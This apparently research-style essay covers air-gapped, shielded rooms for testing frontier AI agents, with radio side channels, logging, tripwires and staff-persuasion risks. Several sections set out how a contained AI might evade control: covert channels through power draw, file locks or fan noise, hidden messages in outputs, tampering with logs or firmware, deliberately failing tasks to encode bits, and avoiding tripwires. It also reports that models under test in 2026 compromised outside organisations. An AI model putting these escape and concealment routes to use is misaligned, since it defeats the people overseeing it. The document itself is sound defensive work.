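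Detecting that a weight affects the signal is much easier than reading its value. Horvath and colleagues estimate that finding one weight in this model could mean searching up to 2^44 (about 18 trillion) possibilities, and an attacker would have to repeat the search for every secret weight. This could be feasible if a developer has changed only a small part of a public model, which is the case they have in mind. In a new frontier model, all the weights are secret. The attacker must also know the model's inputs, which an eavesdropper outside a test room normally wouldn't.

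A shield would be very effective against ModelSpy. In open air, a signal loses 60 dB when the distance grows a thousandfold, so 60 dB of shielding would cut a receiver's range from 6 m to about 6 mm. The 6 mm figure is rough, because the rule breaks down that close to the source, but nobody outside the room could get that near. With the faulty door from the earlier example, which left 12 dB of shielding, the range would still be about 1.5 m, enough for someone standing in the corridor to pick up the signal.

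The alternatives to shielding also have drawbacks. Xiao and colleagues suggest jamming the signal, which could disrupt nearby Wi-Fi, or running dummy models on the same GPU to hide the real one, which slows it down. The second idea is a form of masking, an old remedy. In the 1950s, stations that couldn't control the ground around them could instead run at least ten teletypewriters at once.

### Radio signals that nobody planned

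The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more unusual reason for a shield in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He advises placing a confined AI system in a metal mesh because the system might be able to generate radio waves by moving electrons around its circuits in particular patterns, and so influence nearby radio receivers without a transmitter. A summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, says that a Faraday cage "might do the trick". Solid sheet would block radio waves better than mesh, for the reasons given earlier.

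People often illustrate this idea with an experiment in which a circuit became a radio. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell (2002) describe an attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, without designing it by hand. The target rate was 25,000 cycles a second. A computer used a board of switches to connect ten transistors in many different arrangements, scored the output of each on the real hardware, and combined the best ones to make the next generation.

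Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, and they appeared to be amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The scoring had accidentally encouraged this. Layzell had found that evolution never got started unless he rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise, and a radio signal was steady enough during the 2-millisecond measurement to score well.

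The experiment shows that a search process can exploit a physical effect its designers never considered, but it is weaker evidence about a language model on a standard server. Bird and Layzell give three conditions for a device to develop a new sensor: it must exist in the physical world, its parts must have no fixed function, and those parts must respond to many kinds of disturbance. A server meets only the first. Its chips have fixed circuits, and their transistors switch fully on or off, so small disturbances normally have no effect. The evolutionary process could also rewire its circuit, and it received a score for each attempt. A model under test can't rewire its processor and normally gets no reward for affecting a radio.

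Digital hardware isn't a complete safeguard, though. Bird and Layzell also describe an earlier experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reprogrammable digital chip. The circuit distinguished two tones by using a subtle analogue property of the chip that a conventional designer would have avoided using. An agent that could reconfigure such a chip would be closer to the conditions of the radio experiment than an agent on an ordinary server.

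The evolved circuits only received signals, while Bostrom is mainly worried about a system that sends them. A server can send signals more easily than it can receive them. ModelSpy works because a GPU's calculations change its radio emissions, and an agent that can run programs has some control over those calculations. The physical part of Bostrom's argument is therefore sound.

Whether an agent could make use of these emissions is more speculative. It would have to think of signaling this way, and someone outside would need a suitable receiver and a way to interpret the signal. An ordinary phone or router would treat the emissions as noise. Without an accomplice, it is hard to see what the agent would gain. There is no known published case of an AI system trying this. Even with an accomplice, the agent would probably have no way to receive a reply, so the channel would carry data only outward,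 like a data diode.

### Interference from outside

A shield also keeps outside signals from reaching the test, but this seems to matter very little for language models. Computers work reliably next to phones and Wi-Fi routers, and signals from those devices don't change a model's answers.

Interference matters when the test involves measuring weak signals. When Xiao and colleagues put a busy Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the GPU, ModelSpy's accuracy on layer types fell from 97.1% to 88.4%, but it was 96.6% with the access point 2 m away. Some of Bird and Layzell's evolved oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. That disturbance probably came through the power supply, so a room would have needed good filters as well as metal walls to prevent it.

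A shielded room could also make radio detectors more useful. Bostrom suggests placing detectors around a confined system to catch attempts at radio communication. In an ordinary building, they would also pick up nearby phones and routers, but in a shielded room almost every signal would come from the test equipment or from something that shouldn't be there. This would make a forgotten radio easier to find, though staff could get the same benefit by checking each computer in a shielded room before moving it to an unshielded one.

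### What a radio shield does not stop

Crypto Museum, a website about the history of cipher machines, lists seven kinds of leakage under TEMPEST: radio, induction and conduction, magnetic, power line, acoustic, seismic and optical. A shield for radio signals deals with only some of them, and the list doesn't include people. A test room needs other measures against:

- Data that people carry in or out. The walls make no difference to this, so it depends on rules and searches at the door.
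- Signals on power, telephone or data lines that have no filter. Metal pipes can carry signals too.
- Sound and vibration. NSA found that sound was hard to exploit unless there was a microphone in the same room, which is another reason to keep phones out.
- Slowly changing magnetic fields. Maia and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, recovered the structure of deep networks from a GPU's magnetic field, but Xiao and colleagues note that the sensor has to be within millimetres of the power cable. Keeping strangers away from the machines is therefore a good defence.
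- Persuasion of the staff, who can open the door.

The last of these is the basis of a common objection to Faraday cages. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* criticises the research organisation RAND for calling them a promising safeguard, arguing that an AI system could easily defeat them by manipulating people. This is a good argument against relying on a shield alone, but a shield can still help against eavesdroppers, who may have no contact with the staff.

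### How well the four reasons hold up

Eavesdropping is the best-supported reason for a shield. Governments have known about it since the 1940s, and researchers have shown that it can reveal the architecture of some AI models through an ordinary wall, though nobody has publicly shown that it can steal a frontier model's weights. Guarding against forgotten radios is also a strong reason, even without a published example from AI testing, because the mistake is easy to make and the shield's effect on radios is well understood. Bostrom's reason is still mostly conjecture, and interference is hardly a reason unless the testers are measuring radio signals.

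A developer who wants to keep a new model secret therefore gains more from a shield than one who only wants to keep an agent off the internet. Removing the cables and radios provides most of the isolation the second developer needs, and the shield is a backup in case they missed one.

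## Running a model inside the room

### What fits

A small room has space for the computers that run a frontier model, but not for those that train one. A model with one trillion parameters (also called weights), each taking up one byte, needs 1,000 gigabytes (GB) of memory on its accelerators, which are GPUs or similar chips. According to NVIDIA, its H200 accelerator has 141 GB of memory and uses up to 700 watts. NVIDIA's *DGX H200* describes a server with eight of them, which has 1,128 GB and uses up to about 10.2 kilowatts.

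The model nearly fills this server's memory, leaving 128 GB for working memory. For every token (a word or part of a word) that an agent reads or writes, the server stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. If these take up 0.2 MB per token, which is plausible for a large model, an agent needs 20 GB after 100,000 tokens. One server then has space for at most six such agents. Two linked servers have space for about 60 and draw about 20 kW. A single newer server, the DGX B300, would also be enough. NVIDIA's user guide lists 2.3 TB of memory and a power draw of 14.5 kW, although the product page lists only 2.1 TB of memory.

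Nearly all of this power turns into heat. If the cooling stopped in a room 3 m long, wide and high, 20 kW would at first warm the air by about 0.6 °C a second. The DGX B300 needs intake air no warmer than 30 °C, so air has to keep flowing through the honeycomb vents for the whole test.

The largest AI data centres draw nearly 1,000 megawatts, about 50,000 times as much as the two DGX H200s. Training explains much of the difference. It takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations if the model uses every parameter for each token. At NVIDIA's peak figure of 32 quadrillion operations a second per server, two servers would need about 60 years. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, which shortens the time. Training also needs several times as much memory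 as running the finished model.

### Why disconnecting the computers is not enough

As Babcock and colleagues warned, an air gap does not protect the test data or the test hardware. An agent can edit the record of its own test without an outside connection, or leave a program in a chip that remains there for the next test. Staff might then declare a dangerous system safe, or test a new system on a computer that the previous one had altered.

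A 2016 paper sets out six requirements for a container, the system that encloses an AI under test. An air gap helps mainly with the requirement to block unintended inputs and outputs, but does not fully meet it.

| Requirement | How a disconnected computer can fail it | What a test room could add |
|---|---|---|
| No unintended inputs or outputs | The agent reads deleted files that an earlier test left on the disk | Hardware without radios, new disks, checked media |
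| Trustworthy logs | The agent deletes entries from its own log | A separate recorder that the agent can't control |
| Reliable checks | The agent turns off the program that is meant to stop it | Alarms on another computer and an independent power switch |
| Reproducible runs | Staff see a fault once and can't make it happen again | Fixed software and a record of every input |
| Secure reset | The agent alters firmware, the software built into a component, which survives a disk wipe | Replacement drives and firmware that staff rewrite from outside |
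| Isolation between tests | Two agents on one server signal by slowing each other down | A separate server for each run |

### Setting up the computers

A developer could borrow much of the test procedure from a standard for protecting models against theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, describes an isolated network for frontier models that should resist an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. The draft treats a model that tries to escape as a kind of disloyal insider but has no measures specific to that threat yet, so a test room needs some additions.

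Staff first remove every wireless part. Thiergart and colleagues also accept wireless parts that are only disabled, which is too lenient for testing an agent. They ban cameras and microphones from the area. The computers that hold the weights go into shielded racks inside a shielded facility, partly because an advanced model might be able to send messages through the computers' emissions. The racks must provide 100 dB of shielding from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, although the draft leaves open whether a lower figure would be enough.

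All remaining cables should connect only machines in the room. Besides the model servers, a sensible layout would have at least three cheaper computers: one to run the agent's commands, one to store offline software and documents, and one to record the logs.

The agent's commands should not run on the model servers, because GPUs are hard to secure. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2017 that GPU drivers, the programs that let the rest of the computer use a GPU, are very complicated and need low-level access to the hardware. A flaw in a driver could give the agent control of the server that holds its own weights. Thiergart and colleagues similarly run AI-written experiments outside the area that holds the weights. If the agent needs GPUs for the test, for example to train a small model, the workspace must have its own.

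### Bringing in the weights, software and web pages

One person brings the weights on an encrypted drive, and another brings the key. Before the drive leaves the developer's network, staff calculate a cryptographic hash of each file, a short value that changes if any bit of the file changes. They repeat the calculation in the room and compare the results. If the hashes match, nobody altered the files on the way, though the files could have contained something harmful from the start. At one gigabyte a second, copying the weights takes about 17 minutes. The drive then stays in the room until staff destroy it, because the agent might have written data to it.

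Everything else goes through a staging computer that has no connection to the room. Thiergart and colleagues require software on that computer to screen all outside data for hidden attacks, and people to review what the software flags. They admit that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. They also want the screening to catch jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A safety test may contain jailbreaks on purpose, so the test room's staff would have to exempt the test's own files and check them by hand.

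The library computer replaces the services the agent would normally find online. When the agent tries to install a software package, its request goes to the library, which sends back a saved copy. The library also supplies saved copies of documents and web pages, which makes the test somewhat less realistic. If the agent requests something that nobody saved, it gets an error message, and staff have to bring the file in through staging before they can repeat the run.

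In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues recommend withholding information that could help an AI system plan an escape, such as personal details about the researchers or manuals for the computers it runs on. They thought this was feasible because researchers control everything the system learns from. This no longer describes frontier language models well, because they are trained on much of the public web and have already learned a lot about computer security and psychology. Staff can still withhold local facts, such as their own names, the layout of the room and the position of the alarms.

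### Recording the run

A model usually chooses each token partly at random. The computer generates the random numbers from a starting value, called a seed, so staff can in principle repeat a run by using the same seed and inputs. But GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order when the run is repeated, and the resulting rounding difference can change one token and then everything after it. Staff should therefore record the seed, every token, and every result that comes back from the workspace.

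With a complete record, testers can check the run afterwards on another machine by feeding in the recorded text and comparing the model's calculations at each step. A large mismatch would suggest that someone or something had altered the log or the model. MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from advanced AI, describes a similar check in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. Its design combines the check with air-gapping, physical monitoring and memory wiping to verify what people use AI hardware for.

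The best place to record the run is in the program that passes commands between the model and the workspace, because the agent has some control over the workspace and could falsify records made there. A one-way link carries each entry to the recorder, which can only add it to the end of the file. The recorder also puts a hash of the previous entry into each new one. If staff write down the latest hash at intervals, nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. Thiergart and colleagues also call for tamper-evident logs. Such a log reliably shows what the agent wrote and did, but the agent's explanation of its actions may still be false.

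Runs that must not influence each other need separate servers with no cable between them. On a shared server, two agents could communicate without a network if one alternated between heavy and light work while the other measured how fast its own programs ran. But if the two DGX H200s run separate tests, each has to hold a full copy of the model, which brings each test back to 128 GB of working memory.

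### Stopping the run

Babcock and colleagues use the word tripwire for a system that shuts an AI down when it detects a sign of danger. The sign can be a technical event, such as a program running where it shouldn't, or evidence that the AI is planning to deceive its developers. In 2017 they considered it too early to design tripwires for deception, because nobody knew how future systems would work. Many current models write out their reasoning as text, so a basic tripwire for deception could check that text, although it may leave out some of what influences the model's actions.

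Babcock and colleagues also suggest a tripwire in the form of a fake escape route, which would suit an air-gapped room. Staff could give the workspace what looks like a forgotten internet connection but leads only to an alarm. Harmless programs that look for updates could also set it off, and Babcock and colleagues worry that developers will ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to give false alarms. Staff would therefore have to test it first with ordinary software.

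The power switch should be outside the room and wired directly into the supply, so that no software can override it. It has to be between the servers and any backup battery, or the battery will keep them running. A DGX B300 has 12 power inlets, so unplugging it by hand would take longer than using a switch. The recorder needs a separate supply so that it keeps working after staff cut the power to the rest of the equipment. Cutting the power also erases the servers' working memory, which may contain evidence of what went wrong, but stopping the system quickly is more important.

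An off switch works only if somebody decides to use it. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that a system that understood its situation might find ways around the switch, and the simplest would be to avoid giving anyone a reason to press it.

### Getting the results out

Thiergart and colleagues describe a network that keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", groups of computers linked to the rest of the developer's isolated network. They call the enclaves air-gapped despite this link. To protect the weights, hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, but the draft does not specify the limit.

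A test room could put the same kind of limit on an outward data diode. A link of 10 kilobits a second can carry the text of about six agents, each writing 50 tokens a second. A terabyte of weights would take about 25 years to leave at that speed. The limit does little to protect small secrets, since 36 megabytes could still get out in eight hours.

After the run, staff can copy the results to a new drive and open them on another disconnected computer. Babcock and colleagues point out that an AI could hide messages in an image, or code that exploits a flaw in the image viewer. Plain text is therefore a safer format for results, although it can also contain hidden messages.

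The agent might also send information by varying how hard the servers work, which changes how much electricity they draw. Power filters let such slow changes through. At one bit a second, an agent could send about 600 words in eight hours to someone who could read the meter. Thiergart and colleagues require dedicated power conditioning against this sort of analysis of power use. Keeping outsiders away from the meter would also help.

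### Cleaning up afterwards

Once the results are out, staff switch everything off, which clears the accelerators' memory. They then remove and destroy the drives (a DGX B300 has ten).

Firmware is harder to deal with. A server has firmware in its accelerators, motherboard, drives, network cards and management controller, and an agent that altered any of it could leave something behind for the next test. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators to reject any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. For the other parts, staff would need to rewrite the chips with an external device, because a compromised chip could falsely report that an update had succeeded.

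This is another reason to run the agent's commands on a computer cheap enough to scrap after a worrying test. The model servers are too expensive to scrap, but they can stay in the room for later tests. They should not go back to an ordinary network unless the developer is confident that the reset worked.

A full reset also keeps an AI system from building up knowledge of its testers across runs. Babcock and colleagues list this among their moderate-cost measures.

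### Who may enter and who may read the output

Phones, smartwatches, wireless headphones and personal drives stay outside. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two authorised people to be present at all times, which makes it harder for one person to plug something in by mistake or on purpose. They sort staff into five levels of vetting, and anyone below the highest, including a supplier's engineer, needs a constant escort. Two people must approve operations on the weights, which developers can enforce by splitting a cryptographic key between the two approvers. Each entrance has two interlocking doors to stop intruders from following someone in. If both doors are shielded, the room also stays shielded from radio signals while people pass through.

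Security on this scale would burden staff both at work and outside it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that protecting research secrets from the most capable governments could require limits on remote work, travel and communication, and that some measures might take years to prepare. A developer who mainly wants to contain an agent could probably do without the travel restrictions, but would still need someone on site to run the test.

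The AI system could also escape through people. Babcock and colleagues think this risk is easier to manage than ordinary company security in one respect, because only a few people need to deal with the system directly and the developer can choose and train them carefully. But those people may face very clever manipulation. Others near the room also need some training, since a cleaner or electrician might not realise that plugging in a cable could matter.

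Babcock and colleagues (2016) argue that an untrusted system above a certain level of intelligence should not have two-way conversations with people, and that at a higher level people should handle even its logs with great care. They cite a role-playing experiment in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded people playing his guards to release him, although they had money at stake. Others repeated the result. This shows that some people will give in to argument alone, but the games were informal and do not show how often trained staff would do so.

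A strict approach would let the system answer only a few multiple-choice questions, but that would make most agent tests impossible, because the agent has to write commands and programs. A more practical rule for current agents is that nobody reads their output until the run is over. During the run, the people on site see only the alarms and whether the equipment is working. Other staff read the logs once the power is off, when the agent can no longer respond to their doubts. These readers should have no authority to connect hardware or approve the system's release. The drawback is that the developer has to rely on tripwires to catch a run that is going wrong.

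### How RAND's secure data centre differs

The closest published design may be the one in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which appeared in August. Inference means running a trained model. RAND proposes purpose-built facilities that would protect models from the most advanced government attackers, using three main techniques:

- Partitioning divides the system into separate parts, so that an attacker who gets into one does not automatically control the others.
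- Data diodes carry information between the parts.
- Formal verification provides a mathematical proof that a component follows its specification. RAND applies it to the protocols, or rules, for passing data between the parts. Such a proof is only as good as the specification and its assumptions about the hardware.

RAND argues that developers could build such a facility today with proven technologies, but recommends detailed design work and prototypes first. It accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

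*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) recommends starting a design from the losses it has to prevent, before considering particular threats. Those losses are quite different for RAND's facility and a test room, because RAND is defending a model against outsiders, while a test room also needs containment and trustworthy results.

Comer and Young list system availability, connectivity, the flow of materials, and human presence among the trade-offs. RAND's facility must accept requests and return answers for as long as people rely on it, so information must travel both ways even if each link is one-way. A test room has no outside users and can shut down after every run, but its staff must enter regularly to bring in files and replace hardware, which makes it harder to restrict access.

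A test room could use RAND's diodes and verified components with few changes. Fixed software is less suitable, because an agent that can't install or write a program has little chance to show whether it could exploit a security flaw.

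## The argument for isolating a system whose abilities are unknown

A developer could test a new system on its ordinary network and move it to an isolated room only if the first results looked worrying. The argument for isolating it from the start has four premises:

1. Nobody can fully know a new system's abilities and aims before testing it.
2. The test itself gives the system occasions to act.
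3. Some of the things it might do outside the test would be permanent.
4. Isolation reduces what the system can reach, at a bearable cost.

Therefore, developers should run the first tests in isolation.

The argument also assumes that a bearable burden is worth accepting to reduce the risk of permanent harm. Few people would disagree with that, so the main disputes are about whether the premises are true, and for which systems.

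### Nobody fully knows the system before testing it

The oldest source for this argument, Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), is about ordinary software. Lampson asked how a user could run someone else's program without letting it pass the user's data to the program's owner. He wanted a method that would work for "an arbitrary program", so the user wouldn't need to know what the program would do. A developer with a new AI system is in much the same position, running a program without knowing what it will do.

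Lampson pointed out that such a program can harm its user by doing the job badly or by leaking the data. Wrong results are evidence of bad work, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Likewise, staff testing an AI can score a wrong answer but may never notice a message that got out.

The philosopher David Chalmers applied similar reasoning to a system's aims in a 2010 paper about machines that design more intelligent machines. He argued that even if developers designed a system to be benign, they would want to check this before giving it free access to the world. He also noted that when a system is produced by learning, its designers can only indirectly influence how it turns out, through its starting point, the learning method and the behaviour they reward. This describes today's language models fairly well.

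One objection is that developers may be able to forecast a new model's abilities from those of smaller models before running it, because performance often improves quite regularly as models get larger and train on more data. Babcock and colleagues accept that abilities could grow gradually, which they call a soft takeoff, and that researchers could then learn about them by experimenting along the way.

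But a developer can predict a system's average performance well and still misjudge how dangerous it is. Suppose that breaking into a server takes 50 steps and that one failed step ends the attempt. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would break in about 0.5% of the time. That rises to about 22% if it succeeds at each step 97% of the time, and to about 61% at 99%. A developer who predicted 97% and got 99% would have made a good forecast by most standards, but the agent would be almost three times as likely to break in as predicted. Real agents can often retry a failed step, which changes these numbers, but small forecast errors still matter more on longer tasks.

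Forecasts also cover only the abilities someone thought to measure, and they are less informative about a system's aims. A small model that can't carry out a complicated plan gives little evidence of what a larger model would do once it could. Babcock and colleagues similarly argue that even when progress is gradual, new plans may become possible as a system's abilities overtake people's.

Forecasting therefore reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. For a minor update to a familiar model, the remaining uncertainty may be small enough to make strict isolation unnecessary.

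### The test gives the system occasions to act

Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that for a system with human-level intelligence or above, "testing itself may not be safe". They were concerned that some systems would have reasons to tamper with the test, copy themselves to the internet or persuade staff to do something dangerous.

In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues use a theory known as "basic AI drives" to explain why an advanced system might need to be contained. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption, so the system might try to get resources and avoid shutdown whatever its goal was. They allow that the theory could be false, but suggest that it would still be useful as an upper limit on how difficult containment could be.

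The premise doesn't depend on this theory, though. An agent told to attack a practice server could attack a real one by mistake, or because it pursues the task further than anyone intended. In 2026, models that several companies were testing compromised outside organisations, so it is now hard to deny that tests give models opportunities to do this.

A model is only a file of numbers that does nothing until somebody runs it, and staff can switch it off at any time. Someone might object to isolation on these grounds, but testing an agent means running it, so the stored file's harmlessness doesn't protect a developer during the test.

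The off switch is more useful, but someone has to notice the problem in time. An agent that issues a command every five seconds issues 720 in an hour, so a person who checks the log hourly may be hundreds of commands behind. An automatic alarm shortens the delay if it detects the problem. Even then, switching off the test computer doesn't stop a program that the agent has already left on someone else's machine. Isolation makes the switch much more useful because everything the agent has started is on computers that the switch controls.

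Chalmers thinks that if the systems in a simulated world were conscious, ending the simulation would be a form of genocide, and he suggests slowing it down instead. This concern strengthens the case for isolation, because staff who were reluctant to switch a system off would need good containment even more.

### Some harm would be permanent

Babcock and colleagues argue that many of the scenarios that worry researchers allow no second chance, because an escaped system with dangerous aims or a serious fault could do immense damage before anyone corrected the mistake. Chalmers argues that a very powerful system could be dangerous without being hostile. If it valued scientific progress and was indifferent to human existence, he would not expect people to survive in the long run.

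The premise also holds for systems far less powerful than the ones in these scenarios. A company can restore a damaged database from a backup or replace a stolen password, but it can't make published medical records private again. A developer also can't recall its model's weights once strangers have copied them.

The argument for isolation applies only to systems that might plausibly be dangerous. Nobody needs an air gap to test a model that can barely write a working program, because weak systems do little harm. However, the risk also depends on what the system can access. A mediocre agent with the password to a customer database could do more damage than a much more capable one on an empty computer.

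A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. Isolation is worth its cost when:

p × r × L > C

Isolation is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its extra cost. That expected loss is the probability that the system causes serious harm outside the test if staff run it on an ordinary network, multiplied by the size of the loss and the share of the risk that isolation removes. If isolation costs an extra $2 million and removes 80% of the risk of a $500 million loss, it is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is above 0.5%. If the worst possible loss were $1 million, isolation would cost more than it saved even if the loss were certain.

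These figures are invented, and a real developer would struggle to estimate p for a new system. The loss is also hard to quantify if it might be permanent and very large. Other people would bear much of it, so a developer that counts only its own losses will isolate too few systems.

### Isolation reduces what the system can reach

Lampson started with the strictest possible rule, total isolation, under which a confined program would never call any other program. He rejected this as "quite impractical" because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak information.

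One of his examples uses a rule that stops two programs from opening the same file at once. The confined program opens a file to signal a one and closes it to signal a zero. A program outside reads the signal by trying to open the same file, which fails for a one and succeeds for a zero. With two more files to keep the programs in step, the confined program can send any number of bits without writing to a file.

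A program can also signal by changing how heavily it loads the computer, as two agents on one server might do. Lampson called this a covert channel, one not intended to carry information. He noted that, with a suitable code, any nonzero effect, however small, could carry a message reliably. *The AI containment problem*, an IAI article by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, describes an AI that sends Morse code by controlling a processor's cooling fan.

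Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel that could leak information from even a moderately complex system. He also thought that blocking the known channels could be inefficient, for example because the operating system might have to slow the program down to disguise its activity. A less demanding option was to limit how much information each channel could carry. His note therefore supports a modest version of the premise, that isolation reduces exposure but does not eliminate it.

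An air-gapped room is well suited to testing a system whose abilities are unknown. Because the test computers share no files, processors or network with machines outside, the room removes whole groups of channels to the outside at once, including ones that nobody has thought of. Filters, shielding and one-way links limit many of the remaining channels. Whether this much isolation is acceptable depends mostly on how much realism, access and time the test can give up.

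Later writers were cautious too. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied an Oracle AI, a system that affects the world only by answering questions. They found that even this kind of system posed considerable challenges and described their review of possible controls as generally discouraging, but they still recommended physical controls in all cases. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, tried to give Chalmers's idea a more formal basis and proposed a protocol for safer confinement. He claimed only that the protocol "might delay" harm from superintelligence (intelligence far beyond any human's) while people benefited from that intelligence.

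### Whether a system could persuade its keepers

Shielding cannot contain a system that persuades its operators to connect it to an outside network. The best-known evidence that this could happen comes from games in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and another person played its guard. He talked with each guard by text for at least two hours and could not offer real-world rewards for release.

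He won the first two games, in 2002, and later played three more for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. Five games, with three releases, are too few to establish a release rate. A standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%, and even that assumes the guards were a random sample, when in fact they were people who had heard about the game and wanted to play it.

The transcripts remain unpublished, so nobody else can check which arguments worked or whether they would work on trained staff. Yampolskiy called the games unscientific and thought Yudkowsky had designed them to show that confinement was impossible. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, note the high success rate but say it is unclear how easily a system could manipulate people through its answers alone.

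The games are still worth taking seriously. Before them, some people were confident that nothing could persuade them to open the box, and at least three guards opened it after talking to another human. A system more persuasive than Yudkowsky would presumably do better.

The games are a poor model of a test room in other respects. A guard in the game had to keep talking and could release the AI with a sentence. In a room where nobody reads the output until the run is over, the AI cannot converse with anyone during the run, and at least two people would have to cooperate to bring in a cable. This greatly reduces the AI's opportunity to persuade people, although it could still influence those who read the logs afterwards.

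These precautions would probably be inadequate against a superintelligence. Chalmers thinks that if such a system wanted to escape, "it almost certainly will". The writer Vernor Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers, and so has the equivalent of 114 years to prepare for each hour of their time. Chalmers is more hopeful about the early stages of AI, when he thinks people could reasonably expect to observe systems for at least an initial period without giving them control over the outside world. The argument for isolation is therefore strongest for systems that are capable enough to cause serious harm but not capable enough to outwit everyone they deal with.

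### Whether isolation makes people overconfident

Another objection is that a secure room could make a developer careless. Staff might give the agent more dangerous tasks because they trust the room to contain it, and managers might treat a good result as proof that the system is safe. The system may have behaved well only because it had little to gain from misbehaving in that room.

This is a drawback of isolation, but ordinary test environments have the same problem. Several companies in 2026 wrongly thought their software boundaries would hold. An air gap is at least easier to inspect, since a person can search for a cable or a radio, while one wrong software setting may be hard to find among thousands.

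Babcock and colleagues quote Schneier's Law, the rule that anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break. The obvious remedy is to have outsiders attack the room before the first test. Babcock and colleagues also warn that if the precautions are too inconvenient, a researcher may break something essential to security to get the work done. Adding precautions could therefore give the owners more confidence in a less secure room.

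### A system whose output nobody reads

In an extreme case of isolation, staff put a system in a sealed room, let it run for a year and then destroy the computers without looking at anything it produced. Nobody measures the power it uses or listens to its fans. If the isolation works, the system can't harm anyone outside, but nobody learns anything about it, so the developer gains nothing by running it.

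Chalmers reached much the same conclusion about his leakproof simulated world, which he called "impossible, or at least pointless". A system is useful only if it affects people, and it already affects anyone who observes it. In *Detecting Synthetic Phenomenology in a Contained Artificial General Intelligence*, Pittman and Hanks (2020) describe a similar difficulty in looking for signs of consciousness in a contained system. Containment separates the system from the instruments that researchers would use to study it. They write that "we are screaming into a void" without workable instruments.

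A useful test therefore needs a channel from the system to the people who will decide what to do with it. Staff can choose how much information that channel can carry. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks over eight hours and writes 50 tokens a second, each from a vocabulary of 100,000. The table shows the most information it could pass to the staff through its results.

| What staff see | Maximum information | What they can learn |
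|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | Nothing |
| One pass or fail verdict | 1 bit | Whether the agent met a standard they set beforehand |
| The total score | about 10 bits | How many tasks it completed |
| The result of each task | 1,000 bits | Which tasks it completed |
| The full transcript | about 24 million bits | How it attempted each task |

The total score can take 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000, so it carries about 10 bits (log2(1,001) ≈ 10), too few to contain a persuasive speech or a working computer virus. The individual pass/fail results carry up to 1,000 bits, which could in principle hold a message of about 125 characters, though the agent would have to fail some tasks deliberately to encode it.

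Narrowing the system's output channel makes it harder to send a complicated message, but a simple one may be enough for a dangerous system to get out. If passing the test leads to release, such a system could pass honestly or by concealing what it can do. To catch concealment, staff would want to read the transcript and see how the system reached its answers. A developer can't have both the narrowest channel and the best evidence, because the details that would expose a deception reach staff through the same channel the system would use to deceive them.

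Armstrong and O'Rorke propose two designs to ease this problem for question-answering systems. The first, a low-bandwidth Oracle, can give only a small amount of information in each answer. The second, a counterfactual Oracle, chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. It gets a reward only on randomly chosen occasions when people don't see the answer and a machine later checks it against the facts. On all other occasions people can read the answer, but the Oracle gets no reward, so it has no reason to manipulate them.

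The counterfactual design is clever, but it works only if that reward is the system's only goal. The developer would need to know the system's goals, which are still unknown in a first test. The design also requires questions whose answers a machine can check without human help. It may be a good way to use a system that researchers already understand fairly well, but it isn't a substitute for containing a new one.

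### First tests and later use

The four premises make a good case for isolating the first tests of a system that might be able to cause serious harm. At that stage, the developer knows least about the system and has not yet built much that relies on it, so a delay of some weeks is usually easier to bear than it would be after release. The developer loses some time and money if the system turns out to be weak or well-behaved, but if it is dangerous, the developer finds out while most of the damage it could do is still confined to one room.

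The argument for isolation doesn't show that every first test needs a shielded room, because an offline cluster might remove enough of the risk at a lower cost. The shield mainly protects against outsiders who want to steal information.

The argument also doesn't show that developers should keep systems isolated after testing. The last major objection, that a system useful enough to build must eventually be connected to something, is broadly correct. A model that answers customers or works on live software needs a route to the outside world. Isolating it would remove most of its value, so the premise that the drawbacks of isolation are bearable no longer holds. The developer also knows more about the model's abilities by then, which weakens the premise that they are unknown.

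Babcock and colleagues agree that containment is "not a long-term solution". They see it as a way to develop systems with safer properties, such as learning what people value and helping their creators find and correct faults. A system with both properties wouldn't need a container, but they think developers are very unlikely to get both right on the first attempt. Chalmers suggests removing the barriers in stages if the tests go well, starting with limited communication and only later giving the systems access to the physical world and their own code.

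A good result in isolation doesn't show that even the first of those stages is safe. Live websites and real users give a system opportunities it lacks in a closed room, so a developer needs separate evidence before connecting it. Yampolskiy (2022) argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, and in his IAI article he hopes for "a little more time". If he is right about control, some systems should perhaps never leave the room, and isolation would only give researchers time to look for a better answer.

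When a developer trains a model further or gives it new tools, the model's earlier test results no longer fully describe it, so the argument for isolation applies again to whatever has changed.

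## What the failed test isolations of 2026 show

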